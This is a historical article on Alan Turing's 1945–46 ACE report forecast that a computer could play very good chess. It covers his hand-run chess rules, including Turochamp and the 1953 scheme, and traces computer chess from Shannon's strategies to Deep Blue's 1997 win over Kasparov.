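# Turing's 1945–46 forecast that a computer could play very good chess

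## The ACE report and its passage on chess

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician, a wartime codebreaker and one of the founders of computer science. Over the winter of 1945–46 he designed an electronic computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British government institute at Teddington in London. His design paper, "Proposed Electronic Calculator", is usually called the ACE report. Most of it deals with circuits, memory and arithmetic, but one short passage considers whether the machine could play chess. Turing wrote that it could easily play badly, and could probably play very well if its users accepted an occasional serious mistake. Nobody built a computer of the kind he described until 1948.

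### The machine

Turing's starting point was his 1936 paper, "On Computable Numbers". In it he imagined a machine with a scanner that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. He showed that a single machine of this type, the universal machine, could do the work of all the others if their rules were written on its tape in code. Jack Copeland, editor of *The Essential Turing* (2004), finds the basic principle of the modern computer in this step. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so operators can change its task by loading new instructions. Operators of the big electronic machines of the war years, such as the British Colossus and the American ENIAC, instead had to reset plugs and switches by hand for each new job.

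John Womersley, the first head of the NPL's Mathematics Division, had read Turing's 1936 paper before the war and had bought a few relays out of petty cash to experiment with. In early 1945 he toured the new American machines. That June he met Turing, took him home the same day, showed him John von Neumann's draft design for the EDVAC, an American stored-program computer, and persuaded him to join the NPL. Copeland and Proudfoot tell the story from Womersley's notes in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*. Turing started work on 1 October 1945.

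Turing's report was much more concrete than von Neumann's draft. Carpenter and Doran (2014), in *Turing's Zeitgeist*, count 48 typed pages, with circuit diagrams, sample programs (which Turing called "instruction tables") and a budget of £11,200. The machine was to run at 1 MHz, a million pulses a second, and use 32-bit words and only eleven kinds of instruction.

Memory was the hard part, and Turing explained the choice to the NPL's committee in terms of price. A pound bought ten million binary digits of storage on teleprinter tape, but finding one could mean minutes of unrolling. Valve circuits delivered a digit within a microsecond but stored only one or two per pound. He chose the mercury delay line, a device from radar. A crystal at one end of a tube of mercury turns electrical pulses into sound, a crystal at the other end turns the sound back into pulses, and an amplifier cleans them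 up and sends them round again. If sound takes about a millisecond to cross the tube, the tube holds about a thousand digits at a time. In *Notes on memory (1945)*, fragments of a draft first published in 2005, Turing linked this arrangement to his 1936 paper by describing the mercury as a replacement for the universal machine's tape.

He planned about 200 of these tubes with 1,024 digits each, for a total of 204,800 digits, or about 25 kilobytes. The first Apple Macintosh had 128 kilobytes, so Copeland and Proudfoot are generous in likening this memory to an early Macintosh's. The mathematician Douglas Hartree, who sat on the committee, made a better comparison for 1946 when he said the ACE would hold 6,000 numbers, against 20 in the ENIAC.

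Womersley told the NPL's director that the ACE was not a calculating machine in the ordinary sense. It could handle algebra and logic as well as arithmetic, and it could choose between two sets of instructions according to the sign of a number. Chess requires little more than that. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, and four binary digits can distinguish these thirteen cases. A whole position therefore fits into 256 digits, or eight of the ACE's words, leaving aside details such as the right to castle. Moving a piece means changing some of those digits, and "stop if this square is occupied" is a choice between two sets of instructions.

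### Readers and dates

The report's first readers were the members of the NPL's Executive Committee. Womersley submitted it in February 1946 with his own memorandum, and the committee postponed discussion until 19 March. History of Information's *Turing's Main Hardware Design After World War II, the Automatic Computing Engine* dates Turing's presentation to 19 February, but Copeland and Proudfoot reprint the March minutes, which include his talk.

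In that talk Turing divided the project into four problems, two in engineering and two in mathematics. The last was how to break a job down into instruction tables. A chess program would belong under this problem, but Turing ran out of time before he could treat it properly. The committee members asked him about error checks, series that fail to converge, and money. Chess does not come up in the minutes. Womersley had recommended the machine for gun trajectories (which would take half a minute each to compute), bombing tables, optics and aircraft stability, and on that basis the committee voted unanimously to build it. By then Womersley estimated the cost at £60,000 to £70,000, several times Turing's figure.

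Some historians date the report to 1945 and others to 1946. Copeland and Proudfoot date it to the end of 1945, relying on Michael Woodger, who joined Turing's section in 1946 and later made a note of an NPL file that gave the year as 1945. The file has been gone since 1952. Hodges, in *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers*, places the typescript in early 1946. The 1986 reprint, in a volume containing papers by Turing and Woodger, has "ACE Report of 1946" in its title, but the volume's catalogue description gives 1945. Womersley was describing the report as complete by 13 February 1946, so the proposed dates are only weeks apart, and the difference does not affect the forecast.

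The NPL made a limited number of copies of the ACE report and had none left by 1948. It reissued the text as a technical report in 1972, and MIT Press published the first printed edition in 1986. The people who wrote chess programs in the 1950s are therefore unlikely to have learned Turing's ideas from this passage, though they could have learned them from Turing or his later papers.

### Chess at Bletchley Park

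Turing was thinking about mechanical chess by 1941 at the latest, according to Copeland and Proudfoot, well before he joined the NPL. He had worked since September 1939 at Bletchley Park, the wartime headquarters of British codebreaking, and they say he discussed the subject with colleagues there in his spare time. Their evidence is Copeland's two interviews, in 1995 and 1998, with Donald Michie, a fellow codebreaker. Michie was recalling events from about half a century earlier, and the one document that could confirm his account, a typescript on machine intelligence that Turing circulated, is lost. Carpenter and Doran add that Turing probably also discussed chess with the American mathematician Claude Shannon during the war. Friedel and Kasparov (2017), in *Reconstructing Turing's "paper machine"*, call Turing a fairly weak player despite all the effort he put in (Kasparov is the world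 champion who lost to a computer in 1997).

Bletchley also gave Turing a working example of a machine that found answers by searching. The Bombe, which he designed in late 1939, ran through the possible wheel positions of the German Enigma cipher machine to find the one used for a given message. There were far too many to test by hand, so the codebreakers supplied a "crib", a phrase such as "weather for the night" that probably appeared in the message. The Bombe passed over the positions that did not fit the crib and stopped at the few that did, which people then tested on a replica Enigma.

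In computer science, search means going through possibilities until one works. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens a search and usually, but not always, leads to a good answer. The crib similarly shortened the Bombe's search but could fail, since a wrong guess meant searching for the wrong thing for the whole run. Copeland and Proudfoot call the Bombe the first milestone in the history of machine intelligence, and point out that the possibilities could just as well be positions on a chessboard. The comparison is limited, because the codebreakers could tell at once whether a setting was right by seeing whether it produced German. A chess player has no such check on a move, and faces an opponent who is trying to spoil it.

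The usual way to allow for the opponent is minimax, which means choosing the move that leaves you best off if the other side always finds the best reply. Suppose White is considering three moves, and count a pawn as 1 point, a knight as 3 and a queen as 9.

- White's queen can capture a knight. If Black overlooks it, White is 3 points up. If Black takes the queen in return, White is 6 down.
- White can make a quiet move, after which Black can do no damage. The score stays level.
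- White can give up the queen with a check that Black can only answer by taking it. White is 9 down.

If Black always makes the best reply, the moves are worth −6, 0 and −9, so minimax picks the quiet one. But if White can give checkmate once Black has taken the queen, searching one half-move further (a half-move is one move by one side) would show that the sacrifice wins.

So looking further ahead helps, but the work grows quickly. If each side always has about 30 legal moves, there are 900 ways to play the next two half-moves and 729 million ways to play the next six. A heuristic such as "drop any line that loses the queen" saves much of this work and is nearly always right, but in this position it discards the winning line.

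### The passage

Turing mentions chess on page 16 of the typescript, under the heading "Scope of the Machine". It is the eighth of sixteen headings in *The Design of the ACE*, the online edition of the report. His proposed uses for the machine start with the numerical work the NPL expected and go on to counting butchers and solving jigsaw puzzles. Carpenter and Doran remark that the NPL was certainly not expecting chess.

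Turing asks whether the machine can play chess, and first answers that it "could fairly easily be made to play a rather bad game". "Fairly easily" was bold for a machine that existed only on paper, but the claim itself was modest, since a program that makes legal moves and captures whatever material it can would presumably qualify.

Turing says the game would be bad "because chess requires intelligence", and at the start of the section he had told readers to treat the machine, for the time being, as having none. The rule was sensible for a design paper because it kept the discussion to jobs for which somebody could write complete instructions beforehand and rely on the result. His first answer is so modest because it follows this rule.

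He then relaxes the rule, writing that there are "indications" that the machine can be made to display intelligence, though "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". He does not name the indications. Copeland and Proudfoot think he probably had heuristic search in mind, which is a reasonable guess. The queen sacrifice above fits this reading, because the shortcut that makes the search feasible also occasionally loses the game. The Bombe would have been the obvious evidence, but the Official Secrets Act prevented him from mentioning it. Carpenter and Doran suspect that codebreaking lay behind the jigsaw example too.

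Turing's readiness to accept mistakes is odd for a man who was designing a calculator. The mistakes in the chess passage are bad moves that the machine makes even though every part works and it follows its instructions exactly. They differ from equipment errors, such as a failing valve, which the report deals with in a later section on checking. In March Turing assured the committee that he could make the chance of an undetected equipment error very small.

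Turing concludes that if somebody developed this possibility further, the ACE "could probably be made to play very good chess". He gives no date for this forecast and no standard of play. A fairly weak player might call a good club player "very good", while a reader who knows what happened in 1997 will think of a world champion. In a public lecture a year later, Turing spoke of machines beating human opponents, but here he names nobody for the ACE to beat. He also does not say how many serious mistakes still count as "occasional".

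The forecast is also more cautious than people tend to remember. Turing based it on "indications" that someone would still have to follow up, and he said only that the machine could "probably" play very good chess. In their timeline, Copeland and Proudfoot shorten this to the suggestion that computers *will* play very good chess. That drops the "probably" and replaces "the machine", by which Turing meant the ACE with its 25 kilobytes of mercury memory, with computers in general. Whether the ACE could have played well is a different question from whether computers in general came to do so.

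### What became of the ACE

In April 1946 the NPL's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, hoped to have the complete machine in three years, but it took twelve. The Post Office was to build it under Tommy Flowers, the engineer behind Colossus, but Flowers had a backlog of telephone work and could spare only two men. Turing kept revising the design, reaching Version V by about May and Version VII by the end of the year. One of the two men, Allen Coombs, recalled that whenever they went to ask what to build, last week's idea was already out of date. Meanwhile the NPL was advertising the machine. The *Surrey Comet* of 9 November 1946, extracted in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, described the feats to come from "Britain's new electronic brain".

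In 1947 Harry Huskey, an American engineer on a one-year contract, began building a small test version inside the Mathematics Division. Turing kept his distance from it, and Darwin stopped the work later that year after the head of a rival electronics group complained. That autumn Turing took a sabbatical in Cambridge to study how far a machine could learn from experience. In May 1948 he resigned and moved to Manchester, where the world's first stored-program electronic computer ran its first program a few weeks later.

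After Turing left, his colleagues revived Huskey's plan as the Pilot Model ACE, which ran its first program on 10 May 1950. For some time it was the fastest computer in the world, but it had only a few per cent of the memory that Turing had specified. English Electric sold more than 30 of a commercial version, the DEUCE, and one in Sydney played noughts and crosses. Copeland and Proudfoot believe that with enough engineers, something close to Turing's full design could have been running in the very early 1950s. They point to the MOSAIC, a large computer based on the ACE design that Flowers's two men completed largely on their own. It first ran in 1952 or early 1953, but even it had only 1,030 words of memory.

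The full-scale ACE went into operation at the NPL in late 1958, four years after Turing's death, and at the press day an official announced that Turing's dream had come true. The machine still used valves and mercury delay lines, while other designers were turning to transistors. Its fast store held 800 words of 48 digits, less than a fifth of the capacity proposed in the report of 1945–46. Magnetic drums held much more, but access to them could take up to seven milliseconds.

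## What Turing meant, and the chess rules he worked by hand

Historians have explained Turing's "occasional serious mistakes" in two ways. Copeland and Proudfoot connect the phrase with the shortcuts of heuristic search. Hodges (2008), in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test*, connects it with a theorem of logic. He thinks the phrase could not have made sense to readers of the ACE report, and finds the explanation in Turing's February 1947 lecture in London.

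### Infallibility and intelligence

The lecture was mostly about the ACE, but near the end Turing took up an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Turing and other logicians had proved that no fixed set of rules can settle every mathematical question. In a simple version of the argument, somebody builds a machine, H, that reads the description of any other machine and predicts whether it will ever print *yes*. Somebody else can then build a machine, D, that runs H on D's own description, prints nothing if H predicts that D will print *yes*, and prints *yes* if H predicts that it won't. Either prediction is wrong, so H can avoid a mistake about D only by never answering.

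The objection is that a mathematician stuck on such a question would look for new methods of proof and eventually settle it, so people can do something that no machine can. Turing thought this comparison unfair, because mathematicians make mistakes when they try new techniques and nobody holds it against them. He thought a machine should also be allowed to give an occasional wrong answer where it would otherwise give none. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make mistakes.

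Hodges (2000), in *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose*, argues that Turing already had this reply in mind when he wrote about chess in the ACE report. Hodges's evidence dates from a year after the report, but it closely resembles what Turing wrote there, since in both places he accepts that intelligence involves making mistakes.

But chess is a poor example of Gödel's problem, as Turing's later essay "Chess" (1953) shows. Turing points out that a game has finitely many continuations, provided that the fifty-move rule forces a draw. A machine with infinite speed and unlimited memory could follow them all to the end, mark the final positions as won, drawn or lost, and work backwards to a perfect move. No theorem rules out an infallible chess machine, and real machines make mistakes because they run out of time. This favours Copeland and Proudfoot's explanation. So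 does Turing's remark later in the essay that some flaws in a chess program "must be accepted as a risk", which is close to the wording of the ACE report. But Hodges may still be right about why Turing thought a machine that made mistakes could count as intelligent.

Piccinini (2003), in *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection*, argues that Turing believed mathematicians get past the limits of any one set of rules by inventing new ones, and that a computer could do the same if it could learn. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, quotes a lecture of about 1951 in which Turing called the danger of mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit on new methods. *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (2008) disagrees with the emphasis on learning here. It connects Turing's interest in learning with a different objection, named after the nineteenth-century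 mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. The 1947 lecture gives some support to both sides, because Turing brought up learning in answer to the Lovelace objection and returned to training when he discussed infallibility.

Turing said it would probably be quite easy to write instruction tables with which the ACE could beat an average chess player. Claude Shannon had told him of winning games by rule of thumb, though Turing added that he did not know how good Shannon's opponents were. Turing "would not consider such a victory very significant". He wanted a machine that could learn from experience by altering its own instruction tables, eventually beyond recognition. He compared such a machine to a pupil who had added much to his master's teaching.

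Within a year Turing had changed his standard for calling a chess machine intelligent. In the ACE report, he held that a machine needed intelligence to play chess well. In the lecture, he said that a machine with a good set of tables could beat an average player, but he called it intelligent only once it had improved on those tables. He guessed that experimenters could make real progress with a few million digits of memory, especially if they kept to a limited field such as chess. The ACE as designed would have held 204,800 digits, so it was probably at least ten times too small for the experiments he now had in mind.

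### Turochamp

In the late summer of 1948 Turing and David Champernowne, a mathematical economist, tried out a set of chess rules now known as Turochamp. It was a paper machine, meaning program-like rules that a person carries out by hand. Later historians rely on a letter that Champernowne sent to a computer chess magazine in 1980, reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, and seem not to have worked from a written copy of the rules.

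As Champernowne remembered it, a pawn counted 10 points, a knight or bishop 30, a rook 50, a queen 100, and the king some huge number. Each extra square a piece could move to added one point. Castling earned three, and there were small bonuses for advancing a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) and perhaps for getting a rook to the seventh rank. He and Turing spent most of their effort deciding which moves to follow up. They followed captures at least until no further capture was immediately possible, followed checks and forcing moves further, and dropped moves that looked pointless.

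Champernowne's wife, a beginner, played against the system and lost. The two men concluded that a computer programmed along these lines would have a fair chance of beating a beginner, or at least of reaching a winning position. This is weak evidence that a computer could play "very good chess". Champernowne called his memory of the follow-up rules "infuriatingly weak", and suspected that he and Turing had been slapdash with the arithmetic. Turing later began to program Turochamp for the Ferranti Mark I computer at Manchester but never finished.

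### Why the machine had to choose

Turing published his own rules in "Chess", which appeared in the collection *Faster Than Thought*. He asked only that the machine, given an ordinary position, find "a passably good legal move" in two or three minutes. He did not write out a program, because he thought that anyone who could explain a calculation unambiguously in English could program a computer to do it, given enough storage.

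Turing starts with a simple scheme that considers every move by White, every reply by Black, then another move and another reply, and chooses by minimax. Later in the essay he estimates that a machine might count the 30 legal moves in a position in one second, while a man would need 45 seconds. If there are 30 moves at every turn, the scheme produces 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 final positions. At 30 a second, just listing them would take the machine 27,000 seconds, or seven and a half hours, for a single move. A person working without a break would need about two weeks.

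In 30 seconds, the machine could list the 900 positions after White's move and Black's reply. Turing therefore kept the full list for those two moves, and beyond them followed only the moves most likely to change the balance of material.

### The rules of 1953

Turing calls a move "considerable" if the machine has to examine it. With the machine playing White, the considerable moves are:

- every possible move by White now, and every possible reply by Black;
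- the capture of an undefended piece, or of a piece worth more than the one that takes it;
- any recapture, if the capture before it was considerable;
- any move that gives checkmate.

A position with no considerable moves left is "dead", and the machine stops there and counts material. A pawn is worth 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10, and checkmate is worth 1,000. The value of the position is White's total divided by Black's, W/B.

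Turing preferred this ratio to the difference, W − B, because it encourages the side that is ahead to exchange pieces. Each side starts with 41 points. If White wins a knight, the ratio is 41/38, or 1.08. If the players then exchange queens, it rises to 31/28, or 1.11, although White is still 3 points ahead. Most players would also think White's advantage had grown, since an extra knight matters more when fewer pieces are left to oppose it.

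The machine then works backwards from the dead positions by minimax. Players don't have to capture in chess, so at each later stage the side to move may make a considerable move or leave the position as it stands, whichever is better for that side.

Many moves are equal on material, especially in the opening. Turing broke these ties with a second score, the position-play value, which the machine calculates from the position immediately after White's move, without looking ahead.

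| What the machine counts | Points |
|---|---|
| Moves open to each queen, rook, bishop and knight | Square root of the number, with a capture counting as two moves |
| Defenders of each rook, bishop and knight | 1.0 for one, 1.5 for two or more |
| Moves open to the king, except castling | Square root of the number |
| Exposure of the king | Minus the square root of the number of moves a queen would have from its square |
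| Castling | 1.0 if still possible later, 1.0 more if possible next move, 1.0 more for doing it |
| Each pawn | 0.2 for each rank advanced, 0.3 if a piece other than a pawn defends it |
| Threats to the black king | 1.0 for a threat of checkmate, 0.5 for check |

Because of the square roots, an extra available move adds more to the score for a trapped piece than for an active one. A bishop that goes from no moves to one gains a full point, while one that goes from nine to ten gains less than 0.2.

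White's first move shows how the scoring works. In modern notation, 1.e4 moves the pawn in front of the king forward two squares and 1.e3 moves it one. Neither changes the material, so the machine compares how much each adds to the position-play value.

| Change in the score | 1.e4 | 1.e3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn advances | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Queen gets four moves | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Bishop gets five moves | +2.2 | +2.2 |
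| Knight goes from two moves to three | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| King gets one move | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| King becomes more exposed | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Pawn loses its defenders | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Turing printed a score of 4.2 for 1.e4, with an asterisk to show that every other move scored less. But 1.e3 scores more, so he misapplied his own rules on the first move. Friedel and Kasparov quote a likely explanation from Mathias Feist, a programmer at the chess software company ChessBase. Turing probably saw that the shorter pawn move earned 0.2 less, assumed that everything else was the same, and did not work out its full score.

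### The game against Glennie

In 1952 Turing played against Alick Glennie, a colleague at Manchester, working out his moves from the rules by hand. He described Glennie as a weak player who did not know the system. Friedel and Kasparov say in one place that each move took fifteen to twenty minutes, and in another that it took more than half an hour.

The scoring led to some odd moves. On move 7 the machine pushed the pawn in front of its king's rook forward two squares, earning 0.4 for the pawn and 0.7 for the rook's extra freedom. Turing called this move, and a similar one on the other side of the board, most inappropriate from a positional point of view. But by move 12 the machine was two pawns ahead, and one of its pawns was one step from becoming a queen.

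On move 15 Glennie's knight forked the advanced pawn and the bishop defending it, attacking both at once so that the machine could save only one. The machine attacked one of Glennie's bishops with a rook, which delayed the loss by one move. Turing commented, "Heads in the sand!" The machine then moved its own bishop to safety, and Glennie took the pawn.

The machine missed this because its full list of moves covers only two half-moves, and a fork takes four to win a piece: White's careless move, Black's fork, White's rescue of one piece and Black's capture of the other. At the third half-move, the machine considers only captures, checkmates or leaving the position as it is, and the last looks safe because Black has not taken anything yet. This is a serious mistake in Turing's sense, since every step follows the instructions. He admitted that the machine was "quite defenceless" against forks,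 but said it would not be difficult to improve the program to foresee the simple ones.

The machine lost in 29 moves. In the published version, its queen takes a pawn on the last move, Glennie's rook pins the queen against the king, and White resigns. Turing's typescript has different moves from move 21 onwards and ends in checkmate, also on move 29. Friedel and Kasparov assume he corrected this first version before publication.

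### The reconstruction

In 2004 Feist turned the rules into a working chess engine, but it did not reproduce the game. Friedel and Kasparov say it departed from Turing's moves in ten places, although they mark eleven in their annotated score. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote his own program from Turing's description and got most of the same departures. When Friedel asked Donald Michie, Turing's wartime colleague, where the bug might be, Michie told him to "look for it in Alan Turing", who cared about the general principle, not details.

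Michie was certainly right about the first move. Some of the other departures may have arisen because the engine searched further than Turing did. Friedel and Kasparov report that it searched three half-moves, while Turing's list of considerable moves includes every possibility for only two. His definition of a dead position, "more than two moves ahead", could suggest three, but a full third half-move would have let the machine detect simple forks, which Turing said it could not do. He was therefore probably working with two. A third half-move would also have shown that the final queen move loses the queen, and the engine chose a different move there, so Turing's blunder may well have been a correct application of his rules.

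Garry Kasparov played the engine in public at a conference in Manchester in June 2012, after Turing's centenary. ChessBase (2012) published the moves. Set to look two half-moves ahead, the engine opened with 1.e3, as Turing's rules require. On move 5 it put a bishop where a black pawn could attack both it and the queen, the same weakness Turing had described sixty years earlier. It lost in 16 moves. It had lasted 27 and 30 moves in two practice games the evening before, when it was set to look five half-moves ahead. Kasparov compared the program to an early car, which people might laugh at today but was still an incredible achievement. He thought it could beat most amateurs at five seconds a move, but he was judging Turing's rules on a computer far faster than any Turing used.

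### Outplaying the programmer

Turing called his system "a caricature of my own play". He had based it on an analysis of how he thought while playing, and its oversights were very similar to his. He saw that this might seem to support a popular opinion of the time, that nobody can program a machine to play better than they do. He compared that opinion with the claim that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself. He wrote that both were untrue as far as he knew, but that people accept them easily because ordinary experience supports them and because they feel that a neat proof must exist.

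He countered that a machine following the same rules as its programmer, but faster, could look a move further ahead in the same time. He warned that the advantage was smaller than people might suppose, since computers were much better at calculating cosines than at listing chess moves. By his figures, the machine was 45 times as fast as a man. Each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 30, so a 45-fold advantage allows only one more.

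Turing also returned to learning, suggesting that a machine could try out variations in its method of play, such as different values for the pieces, and keep whichever gave the best results. He was willing to call this learning, though he did not think it quite representative of learning as people know it. He asked who should get the credit if a program went on to discover new and interesting combinations. He compared the programmer to a Defence Minister who orders research into a counter to the bow and arrow, and left readers to decide whether the Minister or the inventor of the shield deserved the credit.

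## From the first programs to the world champion, 1950–1997

Turing did not say how good "very good chess" had to be, so when his forecast came true depends on which opponent a computer had to beat. A computer first beat a beginner (on a small board) in 1956, a club player in 1967, a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988 and the world champion in a match in 1997. The strength of these opponents can be compared using Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points. In the United States, an average tournament player is rated about 1500 and a master at least 2200, while grandmasters are usually rated 2500 or more.

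### Shannon's two strategies

Most early chess programmers started from Claude Shannon's paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon ruled out perfect play because a 40-move game can go in about 10¹²⁰ ways, and a computer that checked a million of them a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The computer therefore has to stop searching early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's sample rule for this estimate gives the usual points for pieces, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move.

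Shannon's "type A" strategy is exhaustive search, which examines every continuation to a fixed depth and chooses a move by minimax. He expected it to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions, so even at a million positions a second (which he called very optimistic), each move would take more than 16 minutes. The search also stops at its fixed depth whatever is happening on the board. If White's queen takes a defended pawn on the last half-move, the computer counts the extra pawn but not the loss of the queen that follows.

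Shannon preferred "type B", or selective search, which follows checks, captures and threats until the position is quiet and drops moves that look pointless. Strong players seemed to work this way. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in the case Shannon cites, the master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon thought a type B program would play "a fairly strong game" at about human speed. But he warned that the program must not discard moves that only look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it.

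### The "rather bad game"

In November 1951, Dietrich Prinz, who worked for the computer maker Ferranti, wrote the first chess program that ran on a computer, the Ferranti Mark I at Manchester. Computer History Museum's *First Tests* explains that the machine was not powerful enough for a full game, so Prinz had it solve "mate-in-two" problems. It looked for a move by White after which White could give checkmate on the next turn, whatever Black replied. This required searching three half-moves ahead, or about 27,000 lines if each side has 30 moves to choose from each turn. Each line either ends in checkmate or doesn't, so the program needed no evaluation rule and could not make the mistakes Turing had in mind. It therefore provides little evidence about Turing's forecast, which concerned games too long to calculate to the end.

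The next program played whole games, but on a 6×6 board without bishops. Paul Stein, Stanislaw Ulam and three colleagues wrote it in 1956 for MANIAC, a computer that the Los Alamos laboratory had used for thermonuclear calculations. Each side has about half as many moves to choose from on the small board, so looking four half-moves ahead takes about a sixteenth of the work. MANIAC took about ten minutes a move and would have needed two hours or more on a full board. The program evaluated positions only by material and mobility, with a pawn worth eight legal moves.

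Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MANIAC and Los Alamos Chess* (2023) describes three games played by the MANIAC computer. In the first, it played badly against itself. In the second, it lost to Martin Kruskal, a Princeton mathematician and skilled player who learned to predict its moves. In the third, it beat a laboratory member who had learned chess a week earlier.

Alex Bernstein, an IBM programmer and experienced player, completed the first program for the full game by 1958. It ran on an IBM 704 and searched selectively, keeping only the seven most plausible moves at each turn. Looking four half-moves ahead therefore led to 7⁴ = 2,401 final positions instead of Turing's 810,000. The program took about eight minutes a move, and novices could beat it. It achieved Turing's "rather bad game" on a full board twelve years after his forecast, although much of that time was spent building computers.

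### A club player

In 1959 Alan Kotok and four other first-year students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began writing a chess program, which could beat amateurs by 1962. Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and a good player, thought he could do better. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, he added fifty heuristics based on his knowledge of the game. His program, Mac Hack VI, ran on a PDP-6 computer and in January 1967 became the first program to enter a human tournament, the Massachusetts Amateur Championship.

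Greenblatt's chess program drew one game, lost four and received a provisional rating of 1239. A report from the time, reprinted by Chess for All Ages (2017), described the computer as a beginner, with some pretty combinations but a very weak endgame. Within the year it had improved enough to beat an opponent rated 1500 and win a trophy for players in Class D (1200 to 1399). Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, called it the first program to play "a creditable amateur tournament game".

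The Computer History Museum gives Mac Hack's rating as 1400. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, in an article for ChessBase, quotes Greenblatt, who believed the official rating was 1523 and recalled a win against a player rated 1720. Either rating is roughly that of an average tournament player. Twenty years earlier, Turing had told his London audience that the ACE could probably beat an average player quite easily.

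### Pruning without risk

Mac Hack was still selective, and better heuristics could reduce but not remove the risk that a selective program would discard the right move. If its filter kept the right move 99% of the time, it would still drop the right move at least once in about one in three 40-move games, and one serious mistake is often enough to lose.

Alpha-beta pruning avoids this risk because it skips a move only after proving that the move cannot affect the choice. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has 30 replies to each, and the computer is looking two half-moves ahead.

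- The computer examines all 30 replies to the first move. Black's best reply leaves the game level, so this move is worth 0.
- The first reply it examines to the second move wins White's queen. This move is worth −9 at most, which is already worse than 0, so the computer skips the other 29 replies.
- Every reply to the third move leaves White at least a pawn ahead. The computer has to examine all 30 to find this out, and then plays the move.

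Alpha-beta search looked at 61 positions instead of 90 and made the same choice as a full minimax search. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) traces the idea to the computer scientist John McCarthy and his group at MIT in the 1950s, and credits the first thorough treatment to a 1963 paper by the Soviet mathematician Brudno.

The saving grows with depth and depends on the order in which the computer examines moves. If it always tries the best move first, a search of four half-moves with 30 moves at each turn needs to examine only 30² + 30² − 1 = 1,799 final positions instead of 810,000. At the speed Turing assumed, this would reduce his estimate of seven and a half hours to one minute. No program can order moves perfectly, since it would have to know the best moves already, but a good guess achieves much of the saving. With perfect ordering, searching one more move by each side multiplies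 the work by 30 instead of 900, so a faster computer can look much further ahead.

Alpha-beta also made bad guesses less harmful. *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* describes a heuristic that picks the right move four times in five. A selective program that relies on it blunders on every fifth move. An exhaustive program can use the same heuristic just to decide which moves to examine first, so a wrong guess only makes the search take longer.

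Programmers found two more ways to save time. A transposition table stores positions the computer has already evaluated, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. In iterative deepening, the computer searches one half-move ahead, then two, then three, and uses the results of each search to order the moves in the next. Monty Newborn, who organised the first computer tournaments, recalled that iterative deepening took programs from good amateur level almost to master level in a year or two.

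Exhaustive programs soon began to win. In 1966–67 one from Moscow beat a selective program from McCarthy's group. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, whose program Chess dominated American computer tournaments in the 1970s, switched to exhaustive search in 1973. In 1980 the exhaustive program Belle and the selective program Chaos tied for the world computer championship, and Belle won the play-off convincingly. The programmers of Blitz also gave up selection. Marsland explains that the time selection saved was often not worth the risk, and that they now had a Cray supercomputer to make up for the lost time.

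Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer, was the most distinguished defender of selective search. His method found a famous sacrifice from his own 1938 win over Capablanca, which a strong program of the 1990s missed. But it also overlooked basic moves that the people he was used to teaching did not need to be told about. It missed checkmates in two moves, and after his team fixed that, it failed to take undefended pieces.

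The exhaustive programs kept half of Shannon's type B strategy. They followed captures and checks beyond the fixed depth until the position was quiet, but no longer discarded moves just because they looked unpromising. Turing's 1953 rules have a similar structure.

### Master and grandmaster

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle with special circuits for generating and evaluating chess positions. It was the first machine to reach master strength, with a rating of 2250 according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The Computer History Museum's *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson* (1982) dates this to 1982, while Marsland gives 1983. Los Alamos instead credits Cray Blitz with reaching master strength first, at the 1981 Mississippi championship, but that was probably its performance in a single tournament, not an established rating.

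Thompson and Condon received $5,000 from a fund set up by the MIT professor Edward Fredkin. Fredkin also offered $10,000 for the first program to reach a rating of 2500, and $100,000 for one that reached world-champion strength. The gaps between these levels are large. A player rated 2250 could expect to score about one point in 25 games against Garry Kasparov, whose rating in the 1990s was around 2800.

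The second prize went to Deep Thought, which graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University built around a single move-generating chip. It searched about 700,000 positions a second. In November 1988, at a tournament in California, it beat Bent Larsen of Denmark, becoming the first computer to defeat a grandmaster in tournament play. Time reported that it tied for first place with the British grandmaster Tony Miles. Kasparov beat it decisively the following year. By then, as Thompson (1990) noted, people could buy a machine of master strength in a shop.

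A grandmaster is a very good player by almost any definition, so Turing's forecast had probably come true by 1988 at the latest, unless by "very good" he meant the best in the world.

### Deep Blue

Three of Deep Thought's developers moved to IBM in 1989–90, and two of them, Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, stayed to build its successor, Deep Blue, with Joseph Hoane. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996 but lost the match 4–2. IBM improved the machine and arranged a second match in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were drawn. Deep Blue won the sixth on 11 May and took the match 3½–2½.

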